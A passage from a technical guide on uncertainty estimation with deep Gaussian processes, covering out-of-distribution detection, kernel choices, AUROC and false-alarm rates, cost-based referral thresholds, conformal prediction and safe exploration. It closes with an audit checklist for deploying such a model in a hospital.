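With $V=0.01$ and $\sigma_1^2=1$, the mean may be up to ten times steeper at $m$ than at zero. The derivation approximates $\mu$ by a straight line around each hidden mean, which is a poor approximation when $h$ ranges from −2 to 2. For $\mu(h)=\cos h$, the slope at zero is 0, so the formula predicts no signal, but the true variance of the means is 0.20.

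### Linear means help in the directions they keep

A linear mean lets a distant patient stay distant, but a PCA mean does so only along the directions it keeps. Suppose there are two test results, PCA keeps the first, and the second layer has the five inducing points above:

| Patient's test results | Distribution of the hidden value | Average r(h) |
|---|---|---|
| First result 10, second 0 | Mean 10, variance 1 | 1.00 |
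| First result 0, second 10 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.01 |

Both patients are equally far from the data. But the second has an average value for the result that PCA kept, so the last layer's $r$ does not distinguish this patient from an ordinary one.

Popescu and colleagues found the same pattern on "banana", a two-dimensional classification dataset with curved classes. Regions of low $r$ extended well beyond the data, in directions set by the projection. They expect the problem not to arise when hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. For a hospital with 50 test results and five hidden units, 45 directions could have this problem. The rarest abnormalities may well lie in those directions, since PCA discards the ones in which the training patients vary least.

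### Comparing hidden distributions instead of samples

An ordinary kernel receives only a sampled hidden value. It has no record of whether that value came from a narrow distribution, as for a familiar patient, or from a wide one. Popescu and colleagues add this information through the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures the cheapest way to move the probability of one distribution onto another. For two Gaussians with means $m,m'$ and standard deviations $s,s'$, its square is

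$$W_2^2=(m-m')^2+(s-s')^2.$$

Their hybrid kernel multiplies the usual kernel on the samples by one on the distributions. In the lengthscale convention used so far, it is

$$k_H=k(h,h')\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{W_2^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The inducing inputs of the later layers become Gaussian distributions as well, and training adjusts their means and variances.

If all the inducing inputs have the same standard deviation $s_0$, the difference in spread sets a floor under the second layer's $r$:

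$$r\ge1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-s_0)^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

The distant patient has $s=1$. If $s_0=0.1$ and $\ell=1$, the floor on $r$ is 0.56, and adding inducing points cannot reduce $r$ below that. For a familiar patient with $s=0.1$, the floor is zero. With five hidden units, the squared differences add up, and the distant patient's floor rises to 0.98.

Training can lower the floor, however, from 0.56 to 0.22 if the inducing inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, or to 0.09 if instead the lengthscale grows to 3. The first layer must also give the patient a wide hidden distribution, because the kernel cannot recover a distance that the first layer did not preserve.

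Popescu and colleagues state a guarantee that an OOD input will have a higher variance in the second layer than a familiar one. It assumes that the OOD input has returned to the prior in the first layer, and that the inducing inputs have a variance much smaller than this prior's and close to that of familiar patients. The proof covers a simplified case, with one inducing point halfway between the hidden means of an OOD patient and a familiar patient. In that case the guarantee requires only that $s_0$ is below the average of the two patients' standard deviations, which is easier to satisfy than the stated conditions. But the proof compares only $r$ and leaves out the spread of the means, which can still be larger for the familiar patient.

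The tests used convolutional models, which apply Gaussian processes to small patches of an image. Popescu and colleagues trained them on MNIST digits and used $r$ to separate these from printed letters (NotMNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and clothing (FashionMNIST). Each cell gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) with 50 and then 100 inducing points:

| Hidden layers | Kernel | NotMNIST | SVHN | FashionMNIST |
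|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.71, 0.69 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 1 | Hybrid | 0.87, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.64, 0.59 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.94, 0.92 |
| 2 | Hybrid | 0.97, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.64, 0.70 | 0.97, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.84 |
| 3 | Hybrid | 0.95, 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.92 |

The hybrid kernel was better or equal in every comparison, with a large advantage on the printed letters of NotMNIST. The evidence that extra inducing points harm the ordinary kernel is less consistent. The clear drops were in the three-layer model on SVHN and FashionMNIST, but the same model improved on NotMNIST. With extra inducing points, the hybrid kernel's AUROC on NotMNIST also fell, from 0.97 to 0.84 with two hidden layers and from 0.95 to 0.86 with three. Some of these changes may be noise, because variation between training runs was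 not reported.

Distorting the digits gave similar results. When Popescu and colleagues swelled parts of a digit by increasing amounts, the hybrid model's score rose steadily whether it had 50 or 100 inducing points. The scores of the ordinary two- and four-layer models responded to the swelling with 50 inducing points but not with 100.

The approach is still under development. *Distributional Deep Gaussian Processes* (Popescu, 2026) reports that a kernel on both spaces consistently improves out-of-distribution detection in convolutional image tasks and improves performance on tabular data.

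### Feature collapse and networks that preserve distance

Popescu describes the underlying failure as feature collapse, in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs end up in similar places in the hidden space. It also affects ordinary neural networks. Training a network to tell cats from dogs does not require it to keep information that distinguishes either from a lorry, and a Gaussian process placed on top of the network's features cannot recover information missing from those features.

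The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues tackles this by constraining the network. It requires the hidden mapping $h$ to satisfy

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower bound stops the network from merging inputs that differ, and the upper bound stops it from exaggerating meaningless differences. In a residual network, each block adds a correction $g$ to its input. If no correction can change by more than $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha<1$, then $B$ blocks give

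$$L_1=(1-\alpha)^B,\qquad L_2=(1+\alpha)^B.$$

SNGP limits $\alpha$ by rescaling the weight matrices during training. The resulting guarantee weakens as $\alpha$ or the number of blocks grows. With ten blocks, $\alpha=0.1$ guarantees that distances keep at least 35% of their original size, but $\alpha=0.5$ guarantees only 0.1%. The trained network may preserve distances much better than its bound. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every distance, so compression brings back the problem of discarded directions.

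The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process made of random cosine features $\phi(h)$ with Gaussian weights. For each class, the precision matrix of the weights is

$$I+\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(h_i)\phi(h_i)^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that class for example $i$. Confidently classified examples therefore reduce the variance very little. In a simplified model with one feature equal to 1, a hundred examples lower the variance from 1 to 0.04 if $p_i=0.5$, but only to 0.50 if $p_i=0.99$. A familiar patient from an easy class can then look unfamiliar, which is one more reason to measure false alarms directly.

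Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2021, constrains the network in a similar way to SNGP but uses a sparse variational Gaussian process for the output. Both methods need one pass through the network and no sampling of hidden layers. However, they treat the hidden mapping as known, so their estimates leave out uncertainty about that mapping. In 2020, SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles on the CIFAR image datasets and on a test of recognising requests outside a chatbot's scope.

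Newer detectors often measure distance in the features of a trained network. A common choice, the relative Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, scaled by a single within-class covariance matrix pooled over all classes, and subtracts their distance from the training data as a whole. Linderman et al. (2026), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, show that this score is closely related to a Bayesian mixture model and generalise the score. On the OpenOOD benchmark, their models could improve on existing methods, especially when classes had different covariances and few examples each. Rare diagnoses fit that description, so a hospital should include such a detector as a baseline. Like any method that works on fixed features, it is limited by feature collapse, because it cannot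 distinguish inputs that the network maps to the same features.

A deep Gaussian process can also collapse familiar inputs onto one another. Popescu and colleagues give a condition under which this happens as layers are added, and conclude that longer lengthscales protect against it. Their inequality suggests the opposite, because collapse follows when its left-hand side is below 1, and that side contains $\sigma_f^4/\ell^4$, which shrinks as the lengthscale $\ell$ grows. This agrees with the critical lengthscale for the prior, above which stacks become constant. Lengthening the lengthscales is therefore not a remedy to rely on.

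### Gaps between clusters of training data

A patient can be unfamiliar without being extreme, such as a 35-year-old at a hospital that has data only on young children and elderly adults. This case needs its own test because a model's distance from the data can be defined in a way that misses it. In their definition of distance awareness, Liu and colleagues use the average squared distance to the training inputs. With equal clusters at −3 and 3, this average is 9 at the midpoint and 18 at either cluster, so the patient in the gap counts as closer to the data than the training patients are. A Gaussian process with a short lengthscale is correctly more uncertain in the gap, because its variance depends mainly on the nearest inputs.

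Bayesian neural networks with mean-field posteriors often fail this test. Foong and colleagues reported in 2019 that they were overconfident between separated groups of observations. A network with one hidden layer shows the cause. If the hidden weights are fixed and the output weights are independent with variances $s_k^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_k s_k^2\,\phi_k(x)^2.$$

For the common activation $\phi_k(x)=\max(0,a_kx+b_k)$, every term is convex in $x$, so the sum is too. The variance in the gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges. The exact posterior can exceed this limit because it includes correlations between the weights.

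A deep Gaussian process trained with DSVI does not have the same limitation within a layer. It keeps the covariances among a unit's inducing values, and $r(x)$ rises in the gap whatever the approximate posterior is. The first layer can therefore detect the gap, but whether the last layer does depends on where the hidden values fall.

Suppose the gap is wide enough for a zero-mean hidden unit to return to its prior. If the two clusters have hidden values near −3 and 3, with an inducing point at each, the unit's draws for the new patient fall mostly between them, and the average $r(h)$ is 0.94 with unit kernel settings. If the clusters' hidden values instead cover the range from −2 to 2, as with the five inducing points above, the average is 0.01. The first arrangement is more likely when the outcome is two well-separated classes, and the second can arise when the outcome varies smoothly.

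Popescu and colleagues analysed the first arrangement, with inducing points at $-c$ and $c$. They conclude that if $\ell^2\ge2c^2$, the average $r$ under uncertainty about the hidden value is no lower than $r$ at the midpoint. This cannot be right, because $r$ has a local maximum at the midpoint, so a little uncertainty always lowers the average. With $c=3$ and $\ell^2=18$, which just meets the condition, $r$ is 0.11 at the midpoint and averages 0.09 over a standard Gaussian. The short lengthscale, which violates the condition, preserves far more of the signal.

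There is little direct evidence on how deep Gaussian processes handle inputs unlike their training data. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested a gap between clusters and found that a three-layer model behaved much like a single sparse Gaussian process. This is encouraging for models that use Wasserstein-2 kernels, but it does not show that ordinary DSVI models do as well. Ober and Aitchison found that independent layers gave unreasonable error bars in a similar gap experiment, but they tested Bayesian neural networks. A builder can test this on the hospital's own data by removing a middle range of one test result, refitting the model, and comparing its variances in that gap with those of a single-layer model.

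### Which score to use

Total variance suits a decision about expected squared error, but it is not always a good detector of unfamiliar inputs. The candidates fail in different ways:

| Score | What raises it | When it misses or misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Total predictive variance | Distance, disagreement between sampled means, noise | Familiar patients with noisy outcomes can rank above unfamiliar ones |
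| r in the last layer | Distance from inducing points in hidden space | Unfamiliar patients can have ordinary hidden values |
| r in the first layer | Distance between test results | It ignores results whose kernel weight is near zero |
| Entropy of the predicted class | Any doubt about the class | Overlap between familiar classes looks the same as unfamiliarity |

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the entropy is highest when the predicted probability is 50%. The prediction for a common kind of patient reaches that maximum if the test results fit both diagnoses equally well, and the prediction for an unfamiliar patient cannot exceed it. The entropy for an unfamiliar patient can also be low, if the patient's hidden values are similar to those of one class.

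Popescu and colleagues therefore score images by $r$ alone. With a separate output for each of $C$ classes, they add up the entropies of the corresponding Gaussians:

$$\frac12\sum_{c=1}^C\big(\log(2\pi r_c)+1\big).$$

They call $r$ "distributional" uncertainty and use "epistemic" only for the learned part of the variance. Under the definitions used for the hospital, both parts are epistemic, because data from the new kind of patient would reduce both.

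The builder should record $r$ for every layer. If a patient's $r$ is high in the first layer but low in the last, the later layers have lost the information that the patient is far from the training data. The hospital can then act on the first layer's value even if the final variance is small. With many input variables, $r$ in the first layer may be high for nearly every patient, so the builder should also check how often it gives false alarms.

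### AUROC and false alarms

AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar patient gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It involves no threshold, and detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of unfamiliar patients once a threshold is set. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores for familiar and unfamiliar patients are Gaussian with equal variance. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients then catches 57% of unfamiliar ones. A detector that separates 80% of unfamiliar patients perfectly but cannot distinguish the rest from familiar patients also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches 81% at the same false-alarm rate.

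Even the better detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar patients are rare. If 50 of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar, it raises about 40 correct alarms and 500 false ones. The hospital should see those counts alongside the AUROC.

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, set the threshold for flagging an input without using any unfamiliar data, as a hospital usually must. They fit one Gaussian process per class to the features of a trained network, using 80% of the familiar examples. They score each held-out example by how much its predictive distribution differs from those of other held-out examples in its class, and set the threshold at a high quantile of these scores, such as the 95th percentile.

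They also prove that an input is flagged once its features are far enough from those of the training examples. The required distance grows when the training examples are tightly clustered. But because the distance is between features, the theorem does not guarantee that an unfamiliar image will be flagged if it has the same features as a familiar one.

At a setting that accepts about 95% of familiar images, the detector flagged the following shares of unfamiliar ones:

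| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 100% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 100% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 76% |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes, cropped | 51% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 42% |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 31% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 18% |

The same images of house numbers went from always being flagged as unfamiliar to mostly being accepted when the training data changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the greater variety within each ImageNet class. Whether an image is unfamiliar therefore depends on the training data and the features the model has learned from them.

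The AUROC values in this study appear to be areas computed from a single threshold, so the full AUROC could be higher. They change with the threshold, which a true AUROC cannot do, and each is within 0.003 of the average of the two rates at that threshold. Some of the rival methods also have values near zero in the ImageNet tests, such as 0.02 for an energy score on SVHN. That score ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, and reversing its sign would give 0.98, so such results are weak evidence that the rival methods fail to transfer.

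### Testing several kinds of unfamiliarity

A model that detects one kind of unfamiliar input may miss another, because each kind depends on a different part of the model. Detecting a value far outside the usual range depends on whether the kernel decays and whether the mean function preserves that direction. Detecting an input in the middle of a gap in the training data depends on where the hidden layers map it. Detecting an unusual combination of ordinary values depends on whether the model compares results jointly. In the convolutional models with the ordinary kernel, AUROC was close to 1 for house numbers but never above 0.71 for printed letters, although the training data and the score were the same.

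The builder should therefore test each kind separately:

- extreme values along directions that the hidden layer keeps, and along those it discards;
- gaps, made by withholding a middle range;
- familiar values in combinations that do not occur in training;
- whole groups withheld from training, such as a clinic, a scanner model or a rare diagnosis.

For each kind of unfamiliar input, the report should give the AUROC and the share of those inputs detected at fixed false-positive rates, such as 1% and 5%, using several training seeds and at least two numbers of inducing points. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* evaluates tumour detection in brain scans at fixed false-positive rates.

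The threshold must be set on familiar patients who were not used in training. If it is meant to flag 5% of them, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 200 patients and 0.5 with 2,000. The false-alarm rate should also be reported by group, because an overall rate of 5% could consist of 3% among common patients and 43% in a rare group that makes up a twentieth of the total. The training data does include patients from the rare group, but so few that the model may be right to report a high variance for them.

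## Setting a rule for when to defer

### From costs to a threshold

Deferral means withholding a prediction and passing the case on. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists deferring to a human expert, deferring to a more powerful model, and collecting more data as options. The hospital defers to a physician, and when it should do so depends on the costs of deferring and of using the model's prediction.

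Suppose that the harm from an estimate is its squared error, and that a referral costs $c$ in the same units. Accepting the estimate has an expected cost equal to the predictive variance, so the hospital should refer the patient when

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_*]>c.$$

*Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss if the true mean and variance are known. To find $c$, the hospital can ask how large an error would have to be to justify a physician's time. If the answer is 0.7 disease stages, $c$ is $0.7^2$, or 0.49.

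For a diagnosis, the corresponding rule is Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper. Let a wrong diagnosis cost 1 and a referral cost $c$. The most probable diagnosis is wrong with probability $1-\max_k p_k$, and the hospital refers the patient when this exceeds $c$. With two possible diagnoses and $c=0.2$, it refers every patient whose probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so an error in the probability changes the decision only if it moves the probability across 0.2 or 0.8.

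The range of probabilities for referral shifts when some errors are more harmful than others. If the loss is 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral, the hospital should refer patients whose probability of disease is between 0.05 and 0.5.

When the number of physicians limits referrals, Denis and colleagues set the threshold at a quantile of the predicted variances, such as the 90th percentile. This requires only past patients' test results, not their outcomes. With 400 past patients, the actual referral rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But a quota can exclude patients who would benefit from seeing a physician. If the 90th percentile is 0.9 and the loss from a referral is only 0.5, these are the patients with variances between 0.5 and 0.9.

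### Total or epistemic variance

The rule so far assumes that the physician makes no errors. Let $A$ be the aleatoric variance, $E$ the epistemic variance and $R$ the physician's expected squared error. Accepting costs $A+E$ and referring costs $c+R$. What $R$ is depends on what the physician can find out:

- A physician who can order a decisive test has $R=0$. The hospital should refer when the total variance $A+E$ exceeds $c$.
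- A physician who knows the true function but sees only the same test results has $R=A$. The hospital should refer when $E$ alone exceeds $c$.
- A physician who can remove a share $\rho$ of the noise has $R=(1-\rho)A$. The hospital should refer when $\rho A+E$ exceeds $c$.

Take $c=0.3$ and a patient with $A=0.6$ and $E=0.05$. The first physician should see this patient and the second should not.

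*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) derives the epistemic rule by penalizing the model only for its regret, which is its loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the true distribution. In the paper's regression example, the inputs are standard Gaussian and the noise variance is $0.1+0.04(x+8)^2$. With a referral cost of 2, the total-variance rule would refer about 87% of inputs even with unlimited data, because the noise variance alone exceeds 2 whenever $x$ is above −1.1. The epistemic rule would eventually refer none as the training data grew.

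Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. When limits apply to both the risk and the regret of the accepted cases, the best rule puts a threshold on $(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E$, with $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. This is the physician's rule above with $\rho=(1-\lambda)/\lambda$.

Aleatoric variance can also be harmless. Henning describes a car in the middle lane before a fork, where half of all drivers steer left and half steer right. The variance of the steering angle is large, and more data will not reduce it. Either direction is safe, but their average would take the car straight into the divider. Because squared error is the wrong loss for this decision, variance is not a suitable trigger for deferral.

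The choice between total and epistemic variance matters most when the noise differs between patients, since otherwise it changes only the threshold.

Referral can also lower accuracy. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), one small language model was right on 94.1% of test prompts by itself. When it passed the tenth of prompts it was least confident about to a larger model that was worse at the task, the combined accuracy fell to 92.9%. The hospital therefore needs to know $R$ for the patients it would refer, because their cases may be hard for physicians too.

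### What a wrong variance costs

Suppose errors larger than 1 are dangerous and the hospital tolerates a 5% risk of such an error. If the errors are Gaussian and the predicted standard deviation is 0.5, the predicted risk is 4.6%, so the hospital accepts the estimate. If the true standard deviation is 0.8, the actual risk is 21%, and 1,000 such patients would have about 211 dangerous errors instead of the predicted 46.

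The Gaussian shape matters as well. A variance of 0.25 only guarantees, by Chebyshev's inequality, that the risk is at most 25%.

In a classifier, the variance affects the decision through the predicted probability. With the probit, a common likelihood, a last-layer mean of $\mu$ and variance of $v$ give a probability of disease of $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+v})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. A mean of 2 and a variance of 3 give 84%, so at $c=0.1$ the hospital refers the case. If the approximation gives a variance of 0.5 instead, the probability rises to 95% and the hospital accepts the prediction.

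An error in the predicted variance does harm only if it changes a decision. Denis and colleagues show that each wrong decision adds the distance between the true variance and the threshold to the expected loss. With a threshold of 0.3, the hospital would wrongly accept the patient whose true variance is 0.64 and predicted variance is 0.25, which adds a loss of 0.34. With a threshold of 0.7, the error adds no loss because both variances are below the threshold and the hospital would accept the patient in either case.

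*Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) accounts for uncertainty in the variance by testing whether it is above or below the referral threshold. The same idea works for a group of patients. If 50 held-out patients have an average squared error of 0.35 and the threshold is 0.4, accepting the predictions for that group looks right. But with Gaussian errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error variance is 0.50, so referral may still be better.

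### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

If every predicted variance is four times too small, a threshold of 0.5 accepts patients whose true variance is as high as 2. The hospital can correct this without changing the model. It groups held-out patients by predicted variance, finds the predicted variance at which their average squared error reaches 0.5, and moves the threshold there, to 0.125. The same correction works for any distortion that preserves the order of the patients, including a constant added to every variance.

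In an error of ranking, a patient with a larger true variance gets a smaller predicted one. No threshold can then refer the first patient and accept the second. Most of the approximations in a deep Gaussian process cause both kinds of error:

| Cause | What a new threshold repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field posterior | Shrinkage shared by all patients | Unequal shrinkage: a correlated unknown falls from 1 to 0.19, while an uncorrelated one stays at 0.5 |
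| KL weight other than 1 | Shrinkage or growth among patients with similar data around them | Changes of order between patients near and far from inducing points |
| Too few inducing points | A noise estimate that is too high for everyone | Low variance at a badly placed point: 0.03 where the exact value is 0.64, and 0.64 where it is 0.01 |
| Posterior collapse | The average size of the variance | The ranking, since every patient has nearly the same variance |

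As an example of the second row, suppose one patient lies exactly at an inducing point, as do 20 training patients, and has a function variance of 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.20 at β = 5. Another patient lies some way from an inducing point whose value the data determine almost exactly, and has a variance of 0.10 at both settings. Raising β from 1 to 5 therefore reverses which patient has the higher variance.

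After posterior collapse, a quantile threshold selects patients for referral almost at random. The system can still appear to work, because the threshold continues to refer exactly 10% of them.

Like recalibration, moving the threshold works only for the kinds of patient in the held-out data.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows how well a ranking works for referral. "Coverage" here means the share of patients whose estimates the hospital accepts, which has nothing to do with the coverage of an interval, so "acceptance rate" is clearer. To compute the curve, sort the test patients from the lowest predicted variance to the highest, and at each acceptance rate average the squared errors of the patients accepted so far:

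| Predicted variance | Squared error | Acceptance rate | Average error of accepted patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.40 |

The area under the curve is roughly the mean of the last column, 0.22. Random referral would give 0.40 at every rate. Sorting by the actual squared errors, which are known only in hindsight, would give an area of 0.19. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area so that the best possible ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The rescaled area here is about 0.15.

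The best ordering ranks inputs by their true expected loss, which can be estimated from data with many human labels per image. A hospital usually has only one outcome per patient, so it must rank patients by their observed losses instead. No model can match that ranking, because observed losses include noise that can't be predicted. If all patients had the same variance, even a perfect model would score about 1.

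The curve depends only on how the variances rank the cases, so multiplying every variance by four leaves it unchanged. The hospital therefore needs both the curve, to detect errors in ranking, and the calibration tests, to detect errors in scale. It should read the curve at the acceptance rate it intends to use, because the area under the curve averages over rates it will never use.

The number of errors a system defers means little without its acceptance rate. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system for classifying surface defects, sent both of its classifier's errors to human review, but it sent 237 of the 270 test samples there. A random choice of 237 samples would have included both errors 77% of the time.

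A good score at detecting unfamiliar inputs cannot replace the curve. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods, including SNGP, on the image dataset CIFAR-10H. The ranking by regret correlated at 0.96 with the ranking by selective prediction, but at only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of unfamiliar images similar to those in the dataset, and 0.04 with the ranking by detection of very different ones.

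### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a wrapper that turns the output of any model into intervals with a guarantee. It needs calibration patients whom the model has not seen. For each one, compute the score $|y_i-\mu_i|/s_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 95%, let $q$ be the 95th smallest score. The interval for a new patient is

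$$\mu_*\pm q\,s_*.$$

If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95. This holds even if the kernel, the likelihood or the approximation is wrong.

However, the guarantee holds only on average, so the intervals can still be unreliable for a rare group. They can be right 97% of the time for 95% of patients but only 57% of the time for the other 5%. A collapsed model gets the same guarantee even though it gives every patient an interval of the same width.

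Unfamiliar patients are not exchangeable with the calibration set. In the earlier recalibration example, where all the held-out data came from one patient, conformal intervals would cover 95% of that patient's outcomes but 84% of the new patient's.

Referral creates a third gap, because the 95% coverage holds across all patients, but the hospital acts only on the predictions it accepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty threshold for accepting an answer instead of the interval. For each candidate threshold, the method estimates the error rate among accepted answers and computes an upper confidence bound on it. It then chooses the largest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target error rate.

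If the hospital limits dangerous errors to 5%, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration patients fails with five dangerous errors, because the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.2%. With four errors, the bound is 4.5% and the threshold passes. Even with no errors, the hospital needs at least 59 accepted patients for a threshold to pass. Trying many thresholds on the same patients weakens the guarantee unless the bounds account for it. This method controls the overall error rate among accepted patients, so a rare group can still have a high error rate. It also requires future patients to resemble the calibration set.

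### Evidence from systems that defer

No study on arXiv appears to test a deep Gaussian process trained by variational inference on referral or abstention, though one may exist in the medical literature. Van der Lende and colleagues see promise in deep sigma point processes for trustworthy AI, but they measured calibration and accuracy, not decisions to defer. The closest evidence comes from studies of single Gaussian processes on top of neural networks.

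In the most detailed test, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (October 2026), Keller, Bloße and colleagues studied SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They took its internal features for up to about 1,500 training demonstrations and computed the exact Gaussian process variance of a new situation given those features. They sent high-variance situations to a supervisor, a second policy with broader training.

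The test covered 500 starting situations in ten household tasks. The supervisors succeeded 78–81% of the time. The primary policies succeeded 24% of the time at first and 47–53% after ten rounds of additional training. Keller and colleagues score referral on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the best order in hindsight, the reverse of the scale above:

| Score used for referral | All situations | Within each task, after ten rounds | Share handled without the supervisor |
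|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the vision-language features | 0.50 | 0.05 | 26% |
| Variance on the action features | 0.51 | 0.11 | 30% |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 21% |
| Number of training demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | none | 32% |

The last column gives the largest share that the primary policy could keep while overall success stayed within two percentage points of the supervisor's. The Gaussian process matched the two-policy ensemble, and the version that used vision-language features was almost 50 times faster to compute. But counting the demonstrations of each task did at least as well. Most of the benefit came from recognising which tasks the training data covered.

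Within a task, the ranking was weak. Chance explains part of this, since 44% of the variation in outcomes after ten rounds occurred between repeated attempts from the same start. Even a ranking based on one observed outcome scored only 0.27. The hospital's equivalent of the demonstration count is the number of training patients with the same diagnosis. If a deep Gaussian process is no better than this count at choosing which patients to refer, its added complexity is not justified.

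An unfamiliar input also does not necessarily cause the model to fail. Both variances detected a strongly reworded instruction almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 and 1.00), although the new wording did not change the correct movements.

*DTI-GP* (Bolgár, Millinghoffer and Antal, 2025) comes closer to the models discussed here because it uses a variationally trained Gaussian process. The model predicts whether a drug acts on a protein, using features from small neural networks. Keeping only predictions with a standard deviation below 0.05 raised the average AUROC per protein from 0.843 to 0.881, but the value of that gain depends on how many predictions the rule discards. The model was also overconfident at high probabilities, the range from which researchers choose drug candidates.

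In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian process to decide who controls a flying robot arm. When the total variance of the estimated position is below a threshold, the automatic system and a human operator share control equally. Above it, the operator has full control. The threshold is an upper bound on the variance seen under normal conditions. Setting it this way corrects for variances that are all too large or too small by the same factor, but the switch to the operator still depends on the variance being higher when perception fails than under normal conditions. In a test with 15 participants, they report better performance and reliability, including when perception failed.

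There seems to be no recent study in which a text-only language model abstains based on a Gaussian process variance computed on its features. SNGP was tested on chatbot requests in 2020. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested variational Gaussian process layers on transformer language benchmarks, but they mainly aimed to improve speed.

### Safe exploration

In safe exploration, the variance is used to choose which experiments to try, and no physician reviews the choice before it can cause harm. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) distinguishes this kind of safe optimisation, in which every trial must satisfy the constraint with high probability, from constrained optimisation, in which only the final answer has to satisfy it.

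The standard method, SafeOpt, keeps a set of settings that are safe according to a Gaussian process and extends it after each trial. *GoSafe* (2021) explains that SafeOpt's safety guarantee is conditional on the Gaussian process model. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) choose the trials that reveal most about the safety constraint and prove a similar guarantee.

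A variance that is too small quickly undermines such guarantees. Suppose a trial is safe if a margin stays above zero, and the rule allows it when the predicted mean is at least two standard deviations above zero. A trial with a predicted mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 passes, with a predicted 0.6% risk of violation. If the true standard deviation is 0.8, the risk is 10.6%. Over 20 independent trials, the chance of at least one violation is then 89% instead of 12%. Checking the variance on held-out data offers little protection, because each new trial tends to lie at the edge of the region the training data cover.

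*Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Gaussian Processes* (Hebbal, Brevault and colleagues, 2019) uses deep models to optimise aerospace designs under constraints. Its trials are computer simulations, so breaking a constraint harms nobody. There appears to be no deep Gaussian process study of safe exploration on arXiv.

### An audit list for a reviewer

**Request before approval:**

- the loss, the referral cost, and the physicians' own error rate on the patients they would receive;
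- the model's depth, width, kernel, mean function and likelihood, its number of inducing points, its KL weight, and the training logs for several seeds;
- the risk–coverage curve, with random referral, a single-layer Gaussian process and a count of similar training patients for comparison;
- the acceptance rate and the rate of dangerous errors at the chosen threshold, with confidence bounds, for each patient group;
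- the referral lists from different seeds, from twice as many inducing points and from a structured posterior;
- the same results for whole groups withheld from training;
- proof that the patients used to set the threshold are not the ones used to test it.

**Block deployment if:**

- the upper confidence bound on dangerous errors among accepted patients exceeds the agreed limit;
- the curve is no better than random referral, or no better than the simple comparisons, in which case the hospital should use the simpler rule;
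- the model accepts a withheld group about as often as familiar patients although its errors there are much larger;
- different seeds refer largely different patients at the same threshold;
- physicians do worse than the model on the patients it refers.

If one group has too few patients to test, the hospital can still deploy the model for the others and refer everyone in that group.

**Monitor afterwards:**

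- **The referral rate.** If the hospital expects to refer 10% of 500 patients a week, a count outside 30 to 70 calls for an investigation. A fall deserves as much attention as a rise, since it may mean that the model is accepting patients it should not.
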